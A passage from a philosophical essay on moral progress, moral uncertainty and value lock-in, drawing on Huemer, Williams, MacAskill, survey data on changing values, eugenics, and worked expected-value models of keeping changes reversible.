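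Huemer gives three reasons for thinking that this was not drift. The changes on separate issues fit a single outlook, have gone in the same direction for centuries, and have affected nearly every society. In the toy model, where each answer flips independently, the changes would not fit together. The first reason does not depend on approving of the outlook, since someone who hated liberalism could still see that abolition and votes for women fit the same outlook.

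Huemer also answers the worry that we believe these things only because our culture taught us to. Most of us believe on trust that the Earth is 4.5 billion years old, just as a medieval European would have believed on trust that imbalances of four bodily fluids cause disease. We still know the Earth's age, because the people we trust used a reliable method. Huemer thinks moral reform is reliable in a comparable way. Some people are a little less biased than their neighbours and can see a little further. John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists, and once society had accepted his view, later reformers could go further. Reformers tend to argue better than their opponents and to hold more influential positions, so improvements accumulate.

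The weak point of the analogy is that we can check science by its predictions and cures, whereas Huemer infers the reliability of reform largely from the liberal results. Hassan (2019), in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, argues that people can also come to agree for reasons unrelated to truth, such as a speaker's eloquence or a fear of standing out. In a 1936 experiment by M. A. Sherif, people watched a spot of light in a dark room and at first gave very different accounts of how it moved. When they had to describe the movement to the group, their accounts converged.

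MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the United States government, after its president reported a divine revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Many countries likewise abolished slavery because Britain pressed them to, so widespread abolition is much weaker evidence that slavery is wrong than it would be if each country had reached that conclusion independently.

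The historian Christopher Leslie Brown thinks abolition was not inevitable, and his reason, as summarised by 80,000 Hours, adds to the difficulty. Many slaveholding civilisations contained people who questioned slavery, and enslaved people revolted in some of them, but a lasting movement to ban slavery started only once. If abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several independent movements. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there were 20 separate slaveholding civilisations, each with a one-in-four chance of starting such a movement. The chance of seeing no more than one would be about 2%. Huemer could reply that a society must reach a certain level of education or wealth before people see the truth about slavery, but then those conditions would explain much of the change.

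MacAskill and Moorhouse offer three explanations of the liberal trend that do not appeal to moral truth. The trend may have been a single wave that would have been replaced by a different one if other countries had led the Industrial Revolution or won the Second World War. Liberal societies may do better in an industrial economy. Or globalisation may have rewarded countries for conforming, since shared values make trade easier and war less likely. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, goes further and argues that the historical record fits better with there being no mind-independent moral truths than with people having discovered them.

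If these critics are right, a trend towards a value is poor evidence that the value is right. That would not weaken the case against slavery, which rests on what slavery did to people, not on how many countries have banned it.

### What the surveys show

Huemer's argument also needs the trend to be real. The main evidence for recent decades comes from the World Values Survey, which has been conducted around the world since 1981. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used it to place countries on two scales. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular and rational ones. The other runs from a concern with survival to self-expression, which includes tolerance and a say in decisions. As societies industrialised and then moved into a knowledge economy, they tended to shift towards secular, rational values and self-expression.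 *Global Cultural Change and Anxiety in Children and Adolescents* cites a related finding that 39 of 53 countries moved towards more individualist values between 1960 and 2011.

Countries can move in the same direction and still grow further apart. In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev used survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 to measure how widely the countries' average answers spread on 40 questions about values. Talhelm (2026), in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, reports that the spread grew by 28% overall, and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. The pattern remained when Jackson and Medvedev compared only countries that had taken part in the same waves of the survey. The spread grew most on tolerance and self-expression, mainly because rich Western countries moved away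 from the rest, while neighbouring countries became more alike.

Between each country's first survey and the latest figures, for example, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

Growing wealth does not seem to change values in the same way in every society. Talhelm compares modernisation to water on a seed, because it gives people the means to act on values they already hold. His evidence comes from China, where regions that historically grew rice, which required farmers to cooperate on irrigation, are more collectivist than regions that grew wheat. As China's income per head rose from about $100 in 1982 to about $10,000 in 2020, the correlation between rice farming and a census-based index of collectivism rose from 0.18, which was not statistically significant, to 0.38, which was.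 This counts against the idea that a modern economy by itself produces liberal values.

Whether the world has moved towards a value can also depend on how we count. *Demographic processes constrain global growth in gender egalitarianism* (Akaliyski, Bowen and colleagues, 2026) covers 78 countries with 86% of the world's adults. It combines answers to three questions into a score from 0 to 100. The questions are about women's right to paid work, university education for girls, and women as political leaders.

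| Support for gender equality | 1995 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Average country | 52.1 | 62.5 |
| Average adult in the world | 52.7 | 55.2 |
| Average adult, had each country kept its 1995 share of the population | 52.7 | 57.0 |

The average country became much more egalitarian, but the average view across all people hardly changed, partly because populations grew fastest in countries with less egalitarian views. Within countries, women with less egalitarian views also tend to have more children and to have them earlier. A population's values can therefore shift without anyone changing their mind. Huemer rejects the idea that liberal values spread because liberals had more children, and these figures support him, since people with less egalitarian views now seem to have more children.

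Even in rich countries, the trend is no longer steady. Menkhoff and Wrohlich (2025), in *Traditional attitudes toward gender roles are increasing among young people*, find that the move towards egalitarian attitudes has slowed significantly and in some places reversed. In some countries, young people are more traditional than their parents. Algan and Chatain (2026), in *Le schisme intérieur*, use seven waves of the World Values Survey to argue that Western societies are also increasingly fragmenting from within. Jackson and Medvedev instead found that disagreement rose within some countries and fell within others. The survey's eighth wave, dated 2024–2026, should help settle this.

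Four decades are too short to refute a claim about centuries. But wealth, trade and education grew rapidly in these decades, so if liberal values spread because informed people come to see that they are true, we would expect countries' values to have moved closer together. This evidence does not show what countries would agree on after much better reflection.

### Changes that may have been for the worse

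The surveys cover a limited list of values, and Huemer writes that it is hard to think of an issue on which attitudes have become less liberal. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a utilitarian might regret several changes besides smaller families and factory farming, which did not exist in 1900. In their examples, the growth of imprisonment has inflicted enormous suffering, excessive caution has held back nuclear power and new medicines, and people spend more of their money on things that do little for their quality of life. They admit that these cases are also open to dispute.

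We may overlook past moral losses. If most people recognised a loss, some would campaign to reverse it, so the losses that remain tend to be ones that society accepts. Pointing them out often means defending an unpopular view, and many people would rather keep quiet. Our list of past moral changes therefore probably includes too few losses.

Factory farming also shows a limit of accounts that rely on complaints. Many of the great reforms happened because people who suffered protested, went on strike and built movements, which chickens cannot do. Kitcher counts protections for animals as progress, and his method requires societies to review some assumptions even when nobody complains, but somebody else has to speak for the animals. When those who lose from a change cannot speak, we cannot judge from the absence of protest whether it was an improvement.

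### Reformers who were sure and wrong

Eugenics is an example from the last century of a change in values that many people mistook for progress. The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word in 1883 for improving human stock through selective breeding. By the 1920s many scientists, doctors and social reformers regarded it as humane and modern. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and about thirty American states eventually had one. Doctors sterilised more than 60,000 people under these laws.

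The test case concerned Carrie Buck, a young woman in a Virginia institution whose doctors classed her, her mother and her baby daughter as mentally defective. In 1927 the Supreme Court upheld the state's plan to sterilise her by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". The legal historian Paul Lombardo later reconstructed the case in *Three Generations, No Imbeciles* (2008). Buck had become pregnant after a relative of her foster parents raped her. Her lawyer was a friend of the institution's managers and called no witnesses for her. Her daughter made the school honour roll before dying at eight. In 2002 Virginia's governor apologised for the state's part in eugenics.

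The case is a hard test for the accounts of progress. Holmes argued that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover sterilisation, so he too was extending an idea that his society already accepted. Moody-Adams could say that he distorted the idea, but his contemporaries would have needed some other reason to see that. Huemer's mechanism fits the case poorly because it relies on educated and influential reformers being less biased than their opponents. Here many such people supported the injustice, while the Catholic Church, which many of them thought backward, opposed it. Huemer can answer that society eventually corrected the error, but the operations could not be undone, and eugenics was discredited in large part by the crimes of the Nazis rather than by steady moral insight.

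Kitcher's and Anderson's tests do better. Participants in a conversation that included Buck and the other patients on equal terms, and admitted only well-supported claims, would have been very unlikely to endorse the law. The inclusion test also gives the right answer, since the law took a basic right away from people whom society already despised. Someone in 1927 could have applied both tests without hindsight.

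### Testing a method on settled cases

Almost everyone now agrees about abolition and eugenics, so we can use them to test methods for handling moral uncertainty. A method passes if it would have given the right answer to someone with the credences of the time. In the table, a Briton in 1780 considers abolition and an American in 1920 considers a sterilisation law. The credences and scores are invented, and we assume that a unit of value is the same size on every view.

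| Person and view | Credence | Score of the reform |
|---|---|---|
| 1780: everyone's interests count equally | 0.20 | +100 |
| 1780: only free people's interests count | 0.50 | −2 |
| 1780: property and the established order come first | 0.30 | −10 |
| 1920: the welfare of future generations comes first | 0.30 | +100 |
| 1920: individual rights come first | 0.50 | −20 |
| 1920: preventing births is wrong | 0.20 | −10 |

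The expected choiceworthiness of abolition is 20 − 1 − 3 = +16, and that of sterilisation is 30 − 10 − 2 = +18, so averaging supports both reforms. Following the favourite theory opposes both, and so does choosing the option most likely to be right, since the credence that the reform is bad is 0.80 for abolition and 0.70 for sterilisation. Equalising the variance also opposes both, because with only two options it amounts to comparing credences. Averaging is therefore right only about abolition, and the other three rules are right only about sterilisation.

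The cases differ mainly in their facts. The +100 for sterilisation depends on the eugenicists' predictions about heredity being true. If the predictions had a probability p of being true, and the law would bring no benefit if they were false, the average is 30p − 12, which is negative when p is below 0.40. A cautious person in 1920 could well have put p below 0.40, since the benefits lay generations ahead and rested on a young science. The case for abolition rested on present suffering, which sailors had seen and formerly enslaved people such as Olaudah Equiano described in print. Averaging gives the right answers if people discount speculative benefits properly, but the reformers of 1920 didn't because they were too sure of their science.

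A moral parliament might have reached something like the actual settlement of 1833. In the table, delegates for the view that everyone counts equally would have held only a fifth of the seats. In the actual settlement, the British Parliament paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation, gave the enslaved none, and made most of the freed people work for their former owners for several more years as "apprentices". This was far better than slavery, but most people today would not call it just.

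Testing a method against settled cases of past moral change can reveal its weaknesses, but there are too few such cases to prove it sound. Such tests are also partly circular, since we choose the cases by our present moral views, and a method that passes may only share our blind spots.

The clearest cases of moral improvement, such as the abolition of slavery and the extension of the vote, share some features that were visible at the time. The people harmed by the old practice objected to it, and many of its defenders profited from it. The defenders' factual claims failed when someone tested them, and few of the people who had been freed or given the vote wanted to go back. Compulsory sterilisation was almost the opposite, because the reform harmed the people it targeted and its supporters relied on claims that nobody had properly tested. Campaigners who compare themselves to the abolitionists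 can ask which pattern their own cause resembles.

Some disputed changes, such as women gaining the freedom to have small families, differ from abolition. Few of these women would want to give up that freedom, which counts in favour of the change. But if total utilitarians are right, the main losers are people who never came into existence, and they can neither object nor compare the two arrangements. The example of abolition therefore gives neither side of this dispute reason for confidence.

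## Why lasting changes make moral mistakes more costly

Most of the Americans who supported compulsory sterilisation were sincere, but being sincere did not help them see that they were wrong. People who promote a change in values today may be making the same kind of mistake. How much harm it would do depends on how long the new values last and whether anyone can correct them.

### Reasons to expect errors in our own values

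Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, gives two arguments that liberal Western society is probably guilty of a moral catastrophe without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious wrongdoing with about a million victims a year, or something morally comparable, for which much of society is responsible.

Williams's first argument is inductive. Nearly every past society did terrible things that many of its members sincerely thought right. The Romans prided themselves on being civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, yet they kept slaves and crucified people. It would be a remarkable coincidence if our generation were the first to get everything right. A generation that did so would probably have parents who got nearly everything right, but Williams's own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

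This argument judges past societies by present values, which looks like the circular reasoning discussed in the last section, but the circularity does little harm here. If we are right that past societies were badly mistaken, induction suggests that we are too. If we are wrong about that, then our present values are already badly mistaken, for example in condemning slavery.

Williams's second argument is that there are many ways to be wrong. We may be mistaken about which beings matter, what harms them, how harshly to punish, or how much we owe to the poor or to future people. Suppose that for each of 15 independent questions, we are 95% confident that our practice is not catastrophically wrong. The chance that we have avoided catastrophic error on all 15 is then 0.95^15, or about 46%.

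That figure is sensitive to its assumptions. With 99% confidence on each question, the chance of being right about all 15 is 86%. Our answers may also not be independent, since one moral outlook could support most of them, and errors would then tend to occur together or not at all. Williams thinks his figures are conservative, because a full list would be much longer than 15 and some items would deserve more than a 5% chance of error. He adds that many possible mistakes exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently, which makes it more likely that we are making at least one of them. He seems right that the chance of a mistake is substantial, though nobody could defend a precise number.

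Some philosophers deny that this kind of error is possible, because they think no moral truth exists beyond what people or societies believe. Others think an innocent mistake is never wrongdoing. Williams replies that some Nazis probably believed they were improving the human condition, and that their sincerity did not make their lives a moral success. A blog post about the paper, also called *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, supports his view and gives factory farming as an example of a catastrophe already under way. One reader answered that people in a hundred years may well condemn us, but that their standpoint will be no truer than ours. If that reader is right, later changes to our values cannot be corrections.

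We can know that we are probably making some serious moral mistake without knowing which one. We also cannot guard against every possible mistake, because avoiding one often means risking its opposite. A country that fights fewer foreign wars causes less bloodshed but may leave more people under tyranny. Williams therefore recommends preparing for moral mistakes in general, by learning faster and by keeping society flexible enough to act on what it learns. These preparations do not help if people discover the mistake only after their society has lost the ability to change.

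### Lock-in

Lock-in is an event after which values or institutions no longer change in practice. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) adopts a definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Before a lock-in of values, powerful people and organisations might end up with many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely ever to adopt any outside it. This includes rulers who could change their minds but never will. A lot might still happen in a locked-in society, but only within a narrow range of paths.

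Past attempts at lock-in failed partly because rulers die and cannot choose their successors' values. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove these limits within decades. A government could give an AI system the goal of enforcing a constitution and keep copies of the original to check whether later versions had drifted. Rulers might live indefinitely or design their successors' preferences. They would also face fewer surprises once a single power dominated the world or there was little left to invent.

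MacAskill adds that a modest hold on power could be enough to start the process. A world government that was secure for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He expects events this century to reduce the variance in how valuable the future could be by about a third, mostly through causes other than human extinction or a takeover by AI.

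### Why duration alone does not make a good bet bad

If a mistaken change can last for millions of years, it may seem that we should be much less willing to make any change at all. That doesn't follow. Suppose a change is right with probability p. It adds s units of value per period if it is right and subtracts s if it is wrong, for N periods. Its expected value is

(2p − 1) × N × s

If p is 0.8, the expected value is 6s for a change that lasts 10 periods and 600s for one that lasts 1,000. The possible loss and the possible gain are both a hundred times larger for the longer change. A longer duration therefore makes it more important to estimate p accurately, but it does not change whether the expected value is positive or negative.

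Risk aversion could alter this result, but only if the campaigner's caution increases with the stakes. If she simply counted every loss double, the change would still be worth 0.8s − 0.4s, or 0.4s, per period, however long it lasted. Suppose instead that s is 1 and she values a total of x units at 1 − e^(−x/100), so that each further gain matters less to her and each further loss matters more. She would then accept the change if it lasted up to 138 periods and refuse it if it lasted longer. Whether this attitude is reasonable when the gains and losses fall on other people is a further moral question.

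### When it is better to keep a change reversible

A stronger reason for caution is that people may learn more. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that after n periods society reviews the change. If the change was a mistake, society reverses it with probability q. If it was right, society wrongly reverses it with probability r. After a reversal, the value is 0 per period. The reversible change is then worth

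p × [n + (1 − r)(N − n)] × s − (1 − p) × [n + (1 − q)(N − n)] × s

and it exceeds the value of the locked change by

(N − n) × [(1 − p)q − pr] × s

So keeping the change reversible is better exactly when (1 − p)q > pr. In the table, p = 0.8, N = 1,000, n = 50 and q = 0.5.

| r, the chance of undoing a right change | Reversible change | Locked change | Share of reversals that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
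| 0.05 | 657s | 600s | 71% |
| 0.10 | 619s | 600s | 56% |
| 0.125 | 600s | 600s | 50% |
| 0.15 | 581s | 600s | 45% |

As the last column shows, a review helps if most of the reversals it leads to are justified. This happens when q/r is greater than p/(1 − p), the odds that the change is right. At p = 0.8 the odds are 4 to 1, so a review has to be more than four times as likely to end a mistaken change as to end a right one. If values simply drift, as in the toy model in the previous section, q equals r, and locking in is better whenever p is above 0.5. Both q and r depend on how far we can trust the judgment of later people, which the next section discusses.

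By this test, keeping a value open to revision is not always better. The United States banned slavery in its Constitution in 1865. If our credence that the ban is right is 0.999, a review would pass the test only if it were 999 times as likely to end a mistaken ban as a right one, and no actual review is that good. But Williams recounts that in 1861 Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked any later amendment on the matter. Congress wanted to prevent civil war, and the amendment was never ratified. Williams argues that even the defenders of slavery should have recognised that they might be wrong.

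Overconfident people will fail this test without noticing. Suppose q is 0.5, r is 0.05, and p is 0.8, but the reformers think p is 0.95. Then q/r is 10, which is above the true odds of 4 but below the 19 they believe in, so they will lock the change in and lose 57s on average.

When gains and losses differ in size, we have to weigh their sizes as well as q and r. For change D, which spreads one doctrine, the credence-weighted gain is 4 and the credence-weighted loss is 3.3, so keeping D reversible is better if q/r is above about 1.2. Leaving aside what happens before the review, even a poor review with q at 0.5 and r at 0.15 raises D's average from 0.70 to 1.75. Change R, which improves how people reflect, scored well on all three theories, so on those scores a review could only do harm.

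Bad values may be harder to reverse than good ones. MacAskill points out that the people most likely to become dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic or narcissistic, and that a dictator never has to listen to an opposing argument. A tolerant society, by contrast, lets people argue against tolerance. Suppose a change has probability p = 0.55 of being right, and is worth s per period if right and −s if mistaken. Society undoes a right change with probability 0.30 after 50 periods, but never undoes a mistaken one because its beneficiaries silence their critics. The change is worth 5s on average over the first 50 periods, but about −57s if it can last 1,000 periods, because a mistaken change lasts longer on average than a right one.

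### Option value

Economists have studied a similar problem in decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, independently analysed irreversible choices. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their expected values will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

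A chapter of the OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* gives the example of a forest that people could clear for farming. Keeping the forest for good is worth 320 if its ecological value turns out to be high and 60 if it turns out to be low. Keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140. Suppose the high and low cases are equally likely and clearing it at once is worth 200. Keeping it for good is worth 190 on average, which is less than clearing it at once. Waiting is worth 230 on average, because people can then keep the forest in the high case and clear it in the low case. The 30 gained by waiting instead of clearing at once is the option value, the worth of being able to revise a choice after learning more.

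Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, describes option value as how much better one can expect to do by choosing after learning more than by choosing now. It can never be negative, because someone with new information is always free to do what she would have done without it. Waiting has this value only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and the prospect of learning, but the person choosing need not be averse to risk.

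Option value can be negative for changes in values. In the table, for example, keeping the change open loses 19s when r is 0.15. The economists' decision-maker has the same goals in both periods and uses the new information correctly, but a society may have different goals by the time it reviews a change in values. People who value the original goals can then lose by leaving the choice to that society.

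### How much is moral information worth?

Keeping a choice open is useful only if people learn something in the meantime. In the final chapter of *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill and colleagues calculate the value of moral information, meaning information about morality itself, as the expected choiceworthiness of the best decision with the information minus that of the best decision without it.

Their example is a foundation with $10 million to spend. Malaria nets would provide a year of healthy human life for every $100, or 100,000 years in total. The same money spent on campaigns against cages would give 380 million hens a life outside a cage. The foundation's leader is 99% sure that this has no value, and gives a 1% chance to the view that each hen's improvement is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. If the second view is right, the campaigns are worth 3.8 million years. Their expected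 value is therefore 38,000 years, which is less than that of the nets, so she should buy nets. If she could learn the truth first, there is a 1% chance that she would switch to the campaigns and gain 3.7 million years. The information is therefore worth 37,000 years, or $3.7 million at $100 per year.

Real moral inquiry can reach the wrong answer. If she thinks the prevailing opinion among philosophers is right 90% of the time, consulting it is worth $2.3 million, and if she thinks it is right 75% of the time, about $0.3 million. At 70% it is worth nothing, because she would buy nets whatever the philosophers concluded.

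The campaigner can do the same calculation. Without more information, she should promote R, which averages 2.75. If she knew which theory was true, she would promote D if T1 were true and R otherwise, for an average of 5.55, so perfect moral information is worth 2.80 to her, slightly more than R itself. An inquiry that correctly tells her 90% of the time whether T1 is true is worth about 2.04, and one that is right less than about 63% of the time is worth nothing.

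The foundation's leader and the campaigner can ignore an unreliable inquiry, so it does no harm in either case. But a society that has agreed to be bound by a review must accept its result even if the review is unreliable.

It may also matter which moral question the inquiry answers. Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, describes Rita, who has a sticker worth 32 to her. She can stake it on a fair coin toss to win a mug worth 96. The gamble is worth 48 by ordinary expected value, but 24 on a rival theory that allows caution and weights the prize by the square of its probability. Rita thinks the two theories equally likely, and an oracle offers to tell her which is correct. Consulting the oracle and then choosing is worth 40 on the first theory and 22 on the second, so gambling without consulting it is better on both. Averaging across the theories also favors the gamble,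 which gets 36 to the oracle's 31.

Russell suggests evaluating each theory's verdict only on the assumption that the theory is correct. The oracle then scores 40 and is the best option. But he also shows that always wanting to know the answers to moral questions is, in general, inconsistent with always wanting to know the answers to factual ones. His cases concern how to treat risk, and he says that the examples of MacAskill and colleagues do not generalise to them. The examples still hold where the theories differ only about what is valuable, such as the welfare of hens.

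### Laws that expire

People can design a law or institution so that later generations find it easier to revise. Jefferson went further in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*, concluding that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years. He started from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it but do not own it outright. He then calculated from a French table of deaths that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead within 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years.

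His argument applies even if the earlier generation was right, because he held that even a good law, if it stays in force for longer, is "an act of force and not of right". He also anticipated the objection that the living can always repeal an old law. He replied that the people cannot assemble themselves, factions capture the legislature, and bribery corrupts it, so a law with a time limit is much easier to manage than one that needs repealing.

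*Jefferson and Madison Letters* (Conner, 2025) reproduces James Madison's February 1790 reply to Thomas Jefferson. Madison feared that a government under constant revision would lose the respect that comes with age, and that each renewal would create factions that might not otherwise exist. He warned that if ordinary laws lapsed too, most property rights would end on a fixed date and people would fight over them. He also argued that some debts, such as those incurred in resisting a conquest, benefit people not yet born, who can fairly be asked to help pay them. He preferred to assume that people consent to existing laws unless they say otherwise.

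In the model's terms, Jefferson worried that q is too low when a law stays in force by default, and Madison worried that expiry would raise r. Both could be right, because inertia protects good and bad laws alike. At p = 0.8, switching to automatic expiry is worthwhile if it raises q more than four times as much as it raises r. Automatic expiry is more attractive for a doubtful law than for a constitution that has already worked well. According to Conner, Jefferson himself treated natural rights as unchangeable.

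Williams favours automatic expiry for ordinary policies. His example of what to avoid is Prohibition. The Eighteenth Amendment banned alcohol outright, when it could have given Congress the power to regulate it. Later legislators, who would have seen the ban's effects, could lift it only with the large majority needed for another amendment. Williams also wants society to keep savings for moral emergencies, as it stockpiles supplies for military ones. Ending animal farming, for instance, would mean retraining about half a million American meat workers.

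International agreements can be temporary too. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, gives the example of Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Eleven countries founded it in August 1964 under interim agreements. These required a committee to recommend permanent arrangements by the start of 1969 (*Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*). Governments reached a permanent agreement in 1971, and it took effect in February 1973, by which time Intelsat had more than 80 members (SNAC archival record, *International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium*). MacAskill thinks the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

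Intelsat also avoided the worst problem Madison raised. Its interim agreements stayed in force after the review was due, until the permanent agreement replaced them four years later. The risk of such an arrangement is that nobody finishes the review and the temporary terms become permanent.

MacAskill wants major new laws and institutions to need reauthorisation after a period such as 20 years. If AI makes events move much faster, the period could be measured in computation instead of years. He thinks this is most useful where we do not yet know enough to decide well, such as on what rights to give AI systems and how to share the resources of space.

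### What it costs to keep changes reversible

Frequent reviews end good changes as well as bad ones. Suppose society reviews a change every 19 years, and each review has a 50% chance of ending a mistaken change and a 5% chance of ending a right one. After ten reviews, a mistaken change has about one chance in a thousand of surviving, but a right one has only a 60% chance. If society never restores what it has dropped, nearly all right changes eventually disappear.

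There is therefore a best number of reviews. Starting from p = 0.8, the average value of the change per period is 0.60s with no review, 0.66s after one, 0.672s after two and 0.661s after three. A change that has survived two reviews is about 94% likely to be right, so a third would do more harm than good. This suggests that society should review new values often at first and less often as they pass more reviews. The calculation assumes that the reviews err independently. If the same prejudice affects every review, surviving ten is little better evidence than surviving one, as the long history of slavery shows.

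Postponing a change loses more value than adopting it on trial. In the original example, the first 50 periods are worth 30s on average, so waiting until after the review reduces the value from 657s to 627s. This calculation assumes people would learn as much by waiting, which is doubtful if, as Anderson argues, they learn about moral principles by trying them out. Waiting can also have irreversible effects. The OECD chapter notes that delaying action on global warming avoids irrecoverable spending but lets the damage build up. Similarly, a country that postponed abolition until it was sure could not give back the years that enslaved people lost in the meantime.

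Measures that make society better at correcting itself can be mistakes too. To speed up moral and scientific progress, Williams is willing to consider less privacy, more austere lives, and schools that concentrate on the most talented children. He admits that such extreme measures might need reversing.

While the choice stays open, there is still a risk that someone else will lock in worse values. MacAskill observes that this can make declining to lock in one's own values seem reckless. Liberals and fascists might each fear a later regime run by the other. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I had Protestants burned, and a few years later Elizabeth I executed Catholics and outlawed their Mass.

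The risk of a rival taking over is a reason to lock in one's values only if doing so would keep the rival out. Suppose that at the end of the 50 periods, a rival takes over for good with probability h and imposes values worth −s per period. The reversible change is then worth 657s − 1,577h × s. If locking in the change would prevent the takeover, the locked change is still worth 600s, so it is better once h exceeds about 3.6%. But if the rival is just as likely to overturn a locked change, the locked change is worth 600s − 1,520h × s, and the reversible one is better for any h below 1.

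A race to lock in values can also create the danger that each side fears. MacAskill discusses this risk for the United States and China, either of which might speed up its AI development if the other slowed down. He thinks they could cooperate because each would probably detect the other's acceleration and could respond, and because both countries' leaders have reason to fear changes fast enough to threaten their own position. When neither side can see what the other is doing, each has more reason to act first, even if both would prefer to avoid lock-in.

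## Would reflection bring people to agree?

If people who start with different values would reach the same good ones after enough thought, later reviews of those values will mostly correct mistakes. If they would end up with different values, or agree on bad ones, later reviews will be little better than unguided change. Where reflection would lead people also determines how much it matters which values spread today.

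*Should we expect moral convergence?*, an unsigned working draft, distinguishes several ways civilisations' values might develop. On the moral convergence hypothesis, a wide variety of civilisations would, given enough time, end up with roughly the correct preferences, provided they avoid extinction, permanent collapse and dictatorship by AI. On the path-dependence hypothesis, the values a civilisation ends up with depend predictably on its early conditions. On the random-walk hypothesis, they are more or less a matter of chance. Civilisations could also converge in a bad way, by all adopting whatever values bring economic or technological power.

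### Why the answer sets the stakes

If reflection eventually brings everyone to agree, most changes in values matter only until then, because everyone would either have made the change anyway (low contingency) or will later abandon it (low persistence).

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a choice that depends on whether reflection would bring people to agree. In it, terrorists can make weapons that would kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also make society more authoritarian and less diverse, permanently lowering the value of the future by 5%. The future's expected value is then 95% of what it could have been with the government and 99% without it, so the world should refuse the government. But if later generations would repair the damage, almost none of the future's value would be lost,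 and the world should accept it.

The choice between working on safety and working on values also depends on how likely convergence is. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best feasible future is worth 100 and the chance of survival is 80%. If convergence holds, a surviving civilisation reaches 90 whatever its present values. If it doesn't, a surviving civilisation reaches 5 on average. A safety campaign that adds one percentage point to the chance of survival is worth 0.9 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. A values campaign that would raise the 5 to 6 is worth nothing in the first case and 0.8 in the second. The safety campaign is better if we think convergence is more than about 45% likely.

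The draft considers a more extreme case, in which the chance of convergence is one in a billion. Adding a percentage point to the chance of survival then adds only 10^−11 to the chance of the best outcome. A group of altruists might do better to invest its money until it controls a large share of the world's resources, and then steer humanity. Convergence would also make human extinction less terrible, because if other mammals survived, a new intelligent species might evolve within a billion years and might have as good a chance of finding the right values as we do.

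### The case for convergence

Nick Bostrom has suggested that "many sufficiently good future civilizations would over time asymptote to the optimal track". Forethought compares the idea to a planet's gravity, which captures any object that comes close enough. A civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might, for example, go on to achieve 90%. *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* reports a similar view among some AI safety researchers, who often say it shouldn't matter who does the job as long as it is done correctly.

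One reason to expect reflection to bring people closer to agreement is that many moral disputes rest on disagreements about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Other disputes come from mistakes in reasoning that people would admit if someone pointed them out. If better science and clearer thinking removed both kinds of dispute, people might disagree much less.

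In 1994, the moral philosopher Michael Smith argued from experience that fully rational people would come to want the same things. As Hassan recounts, Smith observed that people already agree about a great deal, that moral argument helped to end many disputes that once looked permanent, and that ignorance or irrationality often explains the disputes that still look permanent. He inferred that the best explanation of agreement among fully rational people would be that they were discovering moral truths.

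Hassan's point that people can come to agree for reasons unrelated to truth applies here too. In one experiment he cites, Chinese men aged 18 to 26 were more likely to accept an unfair offer when it came from an attractive woman. The philosopher David Sobel adds that the winning side has often argued with people who were "poorly positioned to object", such as a minority whose rulers control how its outlook is passed on. These objections weaken Smith's evidence, because we can't tell how much past agreement came from good arguments. They don't refute his prediction, because ideal reflection would exclude the influence of beauty and intimidation.

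The moral philosopher Bernard Williams thought that people might well come to agree about ethics. When scientists agree, the best explanation may be that their answer describes how things are, but Williams saw no coherent hope of explaining moral agreement the same way.

AI might make reflection much better. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can barely do philosophy at all. With advanced AI, each person could run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years and starting from a different point. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) accept that AI could help people reflect far more, but warn that people might not do so in time or might avoid reflection that threatens their identity or interests.

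Their longer Forethought essay, *Convergence and Compromise*, gives reasons to take that warning seriously. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to pursue it, not whether it is wrong. You may suspect that after countless years of moral reflection you would no longer see any justification for putting your partner first, but you would probably still buy them a birthday present. A wiser version of you would also struggle to explain its reasons to you, a task MacAskill and Moorhouse compare to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

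Wealth might also cause convergence. The argument is that people soon have enough for themselves, while there is always more good to do for others. Suppose someone's satisfaction is 100 × ln(x) + y, where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on others. One more unit adds 100/x if she spends it on herself and 1 if she spends it on others, so she keeps the first 100 and gives away the rest. With an income of 200 she gives away half, and with an income of a million she gives away 99.99%.

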